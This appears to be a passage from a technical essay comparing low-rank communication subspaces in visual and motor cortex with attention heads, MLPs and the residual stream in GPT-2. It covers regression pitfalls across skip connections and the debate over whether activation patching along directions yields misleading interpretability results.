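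Eliasof also tested whether the few large patterns are sufficient, by keeping only the largest quarter or half of all patterns at a middle layer and deleting the rest. Deleting the weaker patterns at the most compressed layer disrupted how later layers compare the answer options, and did so more than the same deletion at layers before or after it. Later layers depend on some of the weaker patterns even where a few patterns contain most of the variance.

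## What the cortical and transformer subspaces share and where they differ

The regression from V1 to V2 and an attention head in GPT-2 both apply a linear map whose rank is lower than its number of inputs, so the source's activity can change in some ways without affecting that particular target.

The same is true of any linear map from many numbers to few. Converting a colour photograph to grey replaces the three numbers for each pixel with one weighted sum, and many colour changes leave that sum unchanged. The analogy between cortex and transformers is useful only if findings about one help us interpret the other, and that depends on details where they differ.

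Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two kinds of subspace, so any point-by-point comparison is an inference from two separate literatures. The nearest attempt is *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026), which proposes a hypothetical mapping from transformer modules to the language areas of the cortex. It places the attention heads of all layers in one area and the residual stream in another, so every head's output passes between areas. In GPT-2 small, the heads' combined output would be 768 numbers per token in each layer, as many as the stream has dimensions, so the mapping doesn't predict a low-dimensional link. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also connects the two fields, but through memory rather than communication between areas.

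### Where the low rank comes from

The designers of GPT-2 small set the size of each attention head at 64 dimensions before training, and anyone can calculate a head's null space from its value matrix. We have no comparable number for the connection from V1 to V2. The reported 2.2 dimensions summarize how two samples of neurons varied together, and the figure fell to 1.16 when Semedo used smaller samples. A direction in a head's null space has exactly zero effect on what the head copies, whereas a private dimension of V1 is one whose effect on the recorded V2 neurons was too small to detect.

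The limit of 64 is therefore more like an anatomical fact, such as the number of V1 neurons that project to V2, than like the cortical result of 2.2. The one or two directions through which GPT-2's inhibition heads affect a mover head are a better match for that result, because the architecture allowed up to 64 and training produced fewer. The evidence still differs in kind, because Merullo and colleagues found those directions in the weights and deleted them, but nobody has deleted a single dimension from the connection between V1 and V2. Such narrow channels are also not the rule in transformers, since induction heads seem to need a wide one.

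### What happens to the activity a target ignores

V1 and V2 consist of different neurons, so each has its own activity space. A V1 fluctuation outside the communication subspace doesn't reach V2, and an area that receives its visual input only through V2 can't recover it.

Transformer components all add to the same vector. Suppose the stream is (3, 5) and a head reads only the first coordinate and adds 2 to it. The stream becomes (5, 5), and the second coordinate is still there for the next layer to read. Activity stays hidden from the rest of the model only if every later component ignores it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for directions of this kind in GPT-2 small's stream after layer 8 and found none. The remaining three layers have 36 heads with 64 query directions each, three times as many as the stream has dimensions, and together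 they cover the whole space. (Layer normalization does remove the vector's mean before any of them reads it.)

The hidden neurons of an MLP are a closer match for V1. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix that produces 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of their activity therefore lie in the matrix's null space, and no later component can recover that activity. V1, however, has several target areas and many internal connections, so activity that is private with respect to V2 can still affect other areas or later activity.

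Transformers are also easier to measure because their heads share one vector. One head's write directions lie in the same space as another's read directions, so the composition score can compare them. The angle between a V1 direction and a V2 direction is undefined because their axes stand for different neurons. Cortical studies can therefore compare subspaces only within one area, as Iyer and colleagues did with the subspaces that relate a source to its different targets.

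### Where the variation comes from

A monkey's V1 responds differently each time the same grating appears, and most studies of communication subspaces analyse those differences. GPT-2 computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so an analyst has to use variation between texts or tokens instead.

A regression on transformer activity resembles a cortical analysis that keeps the average responses to many stimuli. A rank measured over a large body of text is therefore a poor comparison for a rank measured from variation around the response to one grating.

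An analyst could make the transformer analysis more like the cortical one by collecting many texts that end in the same word and subtracting the average residual stream vector at that word from each text's vector. The differences would depend entirely on the earlier text, so they would not be noise. Some of what looks like random fluctuation in V1 may likewise be a response to something the experimenter didn't control, such as a small movement of the animal.

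### How the routing changes

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a text, so a head's read subspace can't change during that time. The activity along that subspace can change, and so can the attention weights, which determine how much the head copies from each token. In the earlier toy example, another head's output lowered the attention weight on a token from 88% to 12%. This cut the token's contribution by a factor of about seven without changing which directions the head could copy.

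Among the cortical proposals, communication through coherence most resembles attention weighting in a transformer. An attention weight, like the phase of a rhythm, favours one source over another and scales everything that the target takes from it. Srinath and colleagues found that when monkeys attended to a stimulus, activity in one area predicted activity in another better, but along the same number of dimensions. Scaling by attention weights could also produce this pattern. But a head calculates its weights by comparing queries with keys, and the experiment didn't test whether the brain makes a similar comparison.

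Wu and Pillow cite recent studies in which the main communication axes often align with task-relevant dimensions, depending on the context. In the brain, this alignment could change because either the axes or the activity changed, but in a transformer only the activity could change it, because a head's axes are fixed.

A single regression would describe this kind of routing badly. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.88 in half of the texts and 0.12 in the other half, regardless of what the token contains. The best fixed map uses the average, 0.5, and explains only 63% of the variance in the head's output, even though the output contains no noise. Some of the V2 variance that V1 activity did not predict could have a similar cause.

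### Regression across a skip connection

Suppose an analyst treats the residual stream before and after one head as if it were two brain areas, and applies reduced-rank regression. To keep the example linear, let the head attend only to the current token. If x is the stream before the head and y the stream after it, then

y = x + Wx

where W is the head's output-value matrix, with a rank of at most 64. The first term is the skip connection, which carries the old vector forward.

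With enough data, least squares recovers the map I + W exactly. This map leaves every vector in the null space of W unchanged, so its rank is at least 704, and it is 768 unless the head exactly cancels some direction. The analyst would conclude that the two "areas" communicate through nearly all available dimensions, although the head contributes at most 64. If the head did nothing (W = 0), the analyst would still find a perfect channel of rank 768.

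The estimated rank can also be far too low. Because the prediction is perfect, the regression ranks dimensions by how much the stream itself varies along them. Suppose the head adds very little, and the analyst reports the smallest rank that reaches 90% of the full fit. If the stream varies equally in every direction, the reported rank is about 692. With the same head, if one direction has 10,000 times the variance of each of the others, that direction accounts for 93% of the total variance and the reported rank is 1.

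In a transformer the remedy is simple. The analyst subtracts x from y and regresses the difference on x, which recovers W.

Real models behave much like the example. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues measured how well a linear map predicts the stream after a layer from the stream before it. The scores were around 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but fell considerably once they subtracted the earlier stream from the later one, leaving only what the layer added. They attribute the high scores partly to how little each layer adds. If a layer's addition has 1% of the stream's variance and is unrelated to it, a linear map explains 99% of the result without predicting any of the addition. This carryover of the stream from layer to layer probably also explains why *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), a neuroscience-inspired study of transformers, found strong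 correlations between a stream coordinate's values in successive layers.

Unequal variance remains a problem even after subtracting the skip connection. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted each MLP layer's output directly from its input in three small models, and the 90% rule gave ranks from 1 to 376. The rank was 1 for GPT-2's layer 2 (counting from 0), where a linear map explained 99.6% of the total output variance but only 16% of the variance of the median output coordinate. One direction varied so much that it dominated the fit, although the layer has 3,072 neurons that can write in many directions.

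Whipp also found that the variance a linear map misses can matter a great deal to a model's predictions. In llama-160m, a linear map explained 96% of the variance in the first MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with that map raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from about 41 to 117.

A skip connection can also make one head's output predictable from that of another head it never reads. Suppose head A reads the stream's first coordinate and copies it to the third, and a later head B reads the first coordinate and copies it to the fourth. Their outputs are perfectly correlated, but their composition score is 0, and deleting A would not affect B. This situation should be common because the skip connection keeps what A read in the stream, where B can read it too.

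*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses reduced-rank regression to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech from a language model's internal vectors. The vectors and the brain activity are related because the model and the listeners process the same words, not because the model sends anything to the listeners' brains.

### What this implies for cortical recordings

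Two samples of V1 neurons can share activity without either sending it to the other, so the 3.5 dimensions within V1 don't measure how many dimensions V1 neurons use to communicate.

A neuroscientist can't subtract V1 activity from V2 activity, because the two have different axes. The nearest equivalent is to predict the target's activity from its own recent past, then measure how much adding the source improves the prediction. Granger causality does this, but it slightly favoured the wrong direction in the mouse motor recordings of Saiki-Ishikawa and colleagues. The method helps account for activity that persists in the target, but it can't remove the effect of an unrecorded input to both areas.

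Whipp's rank of 1 is a reason to be cautious about relying on variance. Semedo's rescaling check makes it unlikely that a few highly variable neurons explain the low rank between V1 and V2. It is harder to rule out that the low-rank fits missed something important in the small share of V2 variance that only the full regression explained, because even a small difference in variance can matter for function.

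### Interventions that recruit silent directions

Interventions seem to avoid these problems, and they are easy to perform in a transformer. In activation patching along a direction, researchers run the model on two prompts and insert the first run's activity along that direction into the second run, leaving activity in all perpendicular directions unchanged. If the output changes to suit the first prompt, the model may use this direction to carry the relevant information, but the result alone does not prove it.

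Makelov and colleagues show how this inference can fail, using a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. An input x produces the hidden activity (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the inserted activity comes from an input of 5.

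| Direction patched | Hidden activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) works as well as patching the third unit, although patching either the first or the second unit alone has no effect. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second unit, which natural inputs never activate.

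The same thing could happen in motor cortex. In the earlier example, two neurons fire at 14 and 6 spikes per second before a leftward reach and at 6 and 14 before a rightward one, and the muscle responds to their sum, which is 20 both times. If an experimenter imposed the first neuron's leftward rate during the rightward plan, both neurons would fire at 14. The sum would rise to 28 and the muscle could contract. The plan would appear to drive the muscle, but the experiment would have created a combination of rates that neither plan produces.

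Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. They searched for the single direction that, when patched, best reversed the model's choice of name, first among the MLP neurons of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Values above 100% reverse the preference, and negative values strengthen it.

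| Activity patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the patching effect depended on activity that the output matrix maps to zero, and patching the entire layer had no such effect. In the stream, the null-space part hardly mattered. The null space there is only that of three mover heads' query matrices, because later components together read every direction in the stream. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction reveals little about what the layer has learned.

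One recommendation is to patch the residual stream, because everything earlier components contribute at a token position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this recommendation. It also chooses subspaces whose activity is nearly independent, instead of those with the largest effects, so that patching one is less likely to create an unnatural combination of activations.

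Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the null-space test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part moves the output from 1 to just 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

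The result of 1.8 depends on the length of the second part. If we scale that part to length one, as they say the original code does, the output reaches 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one direction outside its null space. Without the scaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the correct one. The test can't identify the right direction in this network either way, so their conclusion holds.

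Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are partly arbitrary, since rotating its hidden axes makes (1, 1, 0) the direction that carries the signal. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP provides separate evidence. The MLP may contain two relevant signals that normally cancel, and the patch may separate them. They consider this unlikely because every unused MLP between two communicating heads would probably need such a pair.

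Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard the search as a failure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so patching one of them can shift the model's preference substantially without reversing it. The low percentage makes the example less impressive, but it doesn't explain why removing the null-space part weakened the effect so much.

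The direction in the stream may also be imperfect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching this direction has a larger effect than patching the whole stream. A search that rewards large effects can exaggerate a direction's influence even if the model does use that direction.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention all push activity outside its natural distribution. For example, if natural activity fills a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its usual range. They consider such a departure harmless if it stays in the null space of the later computation, and harmful if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

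In the proposed experiment of stimulating private patterns in the cortex, a pattern chosen as private could lie partly along a direction that the target would respond to, because a regression misses any direction along which the source never varied. The target would then respond even if natural private activity never reaches it. Keeping each neuron's firing rate within its normal range wouldn't prevent this, as the motor example shows. The experimenter would have to check that the whole pattern, including activity already present when the stimulation arrives, resembles patterns that the area produces by itself.
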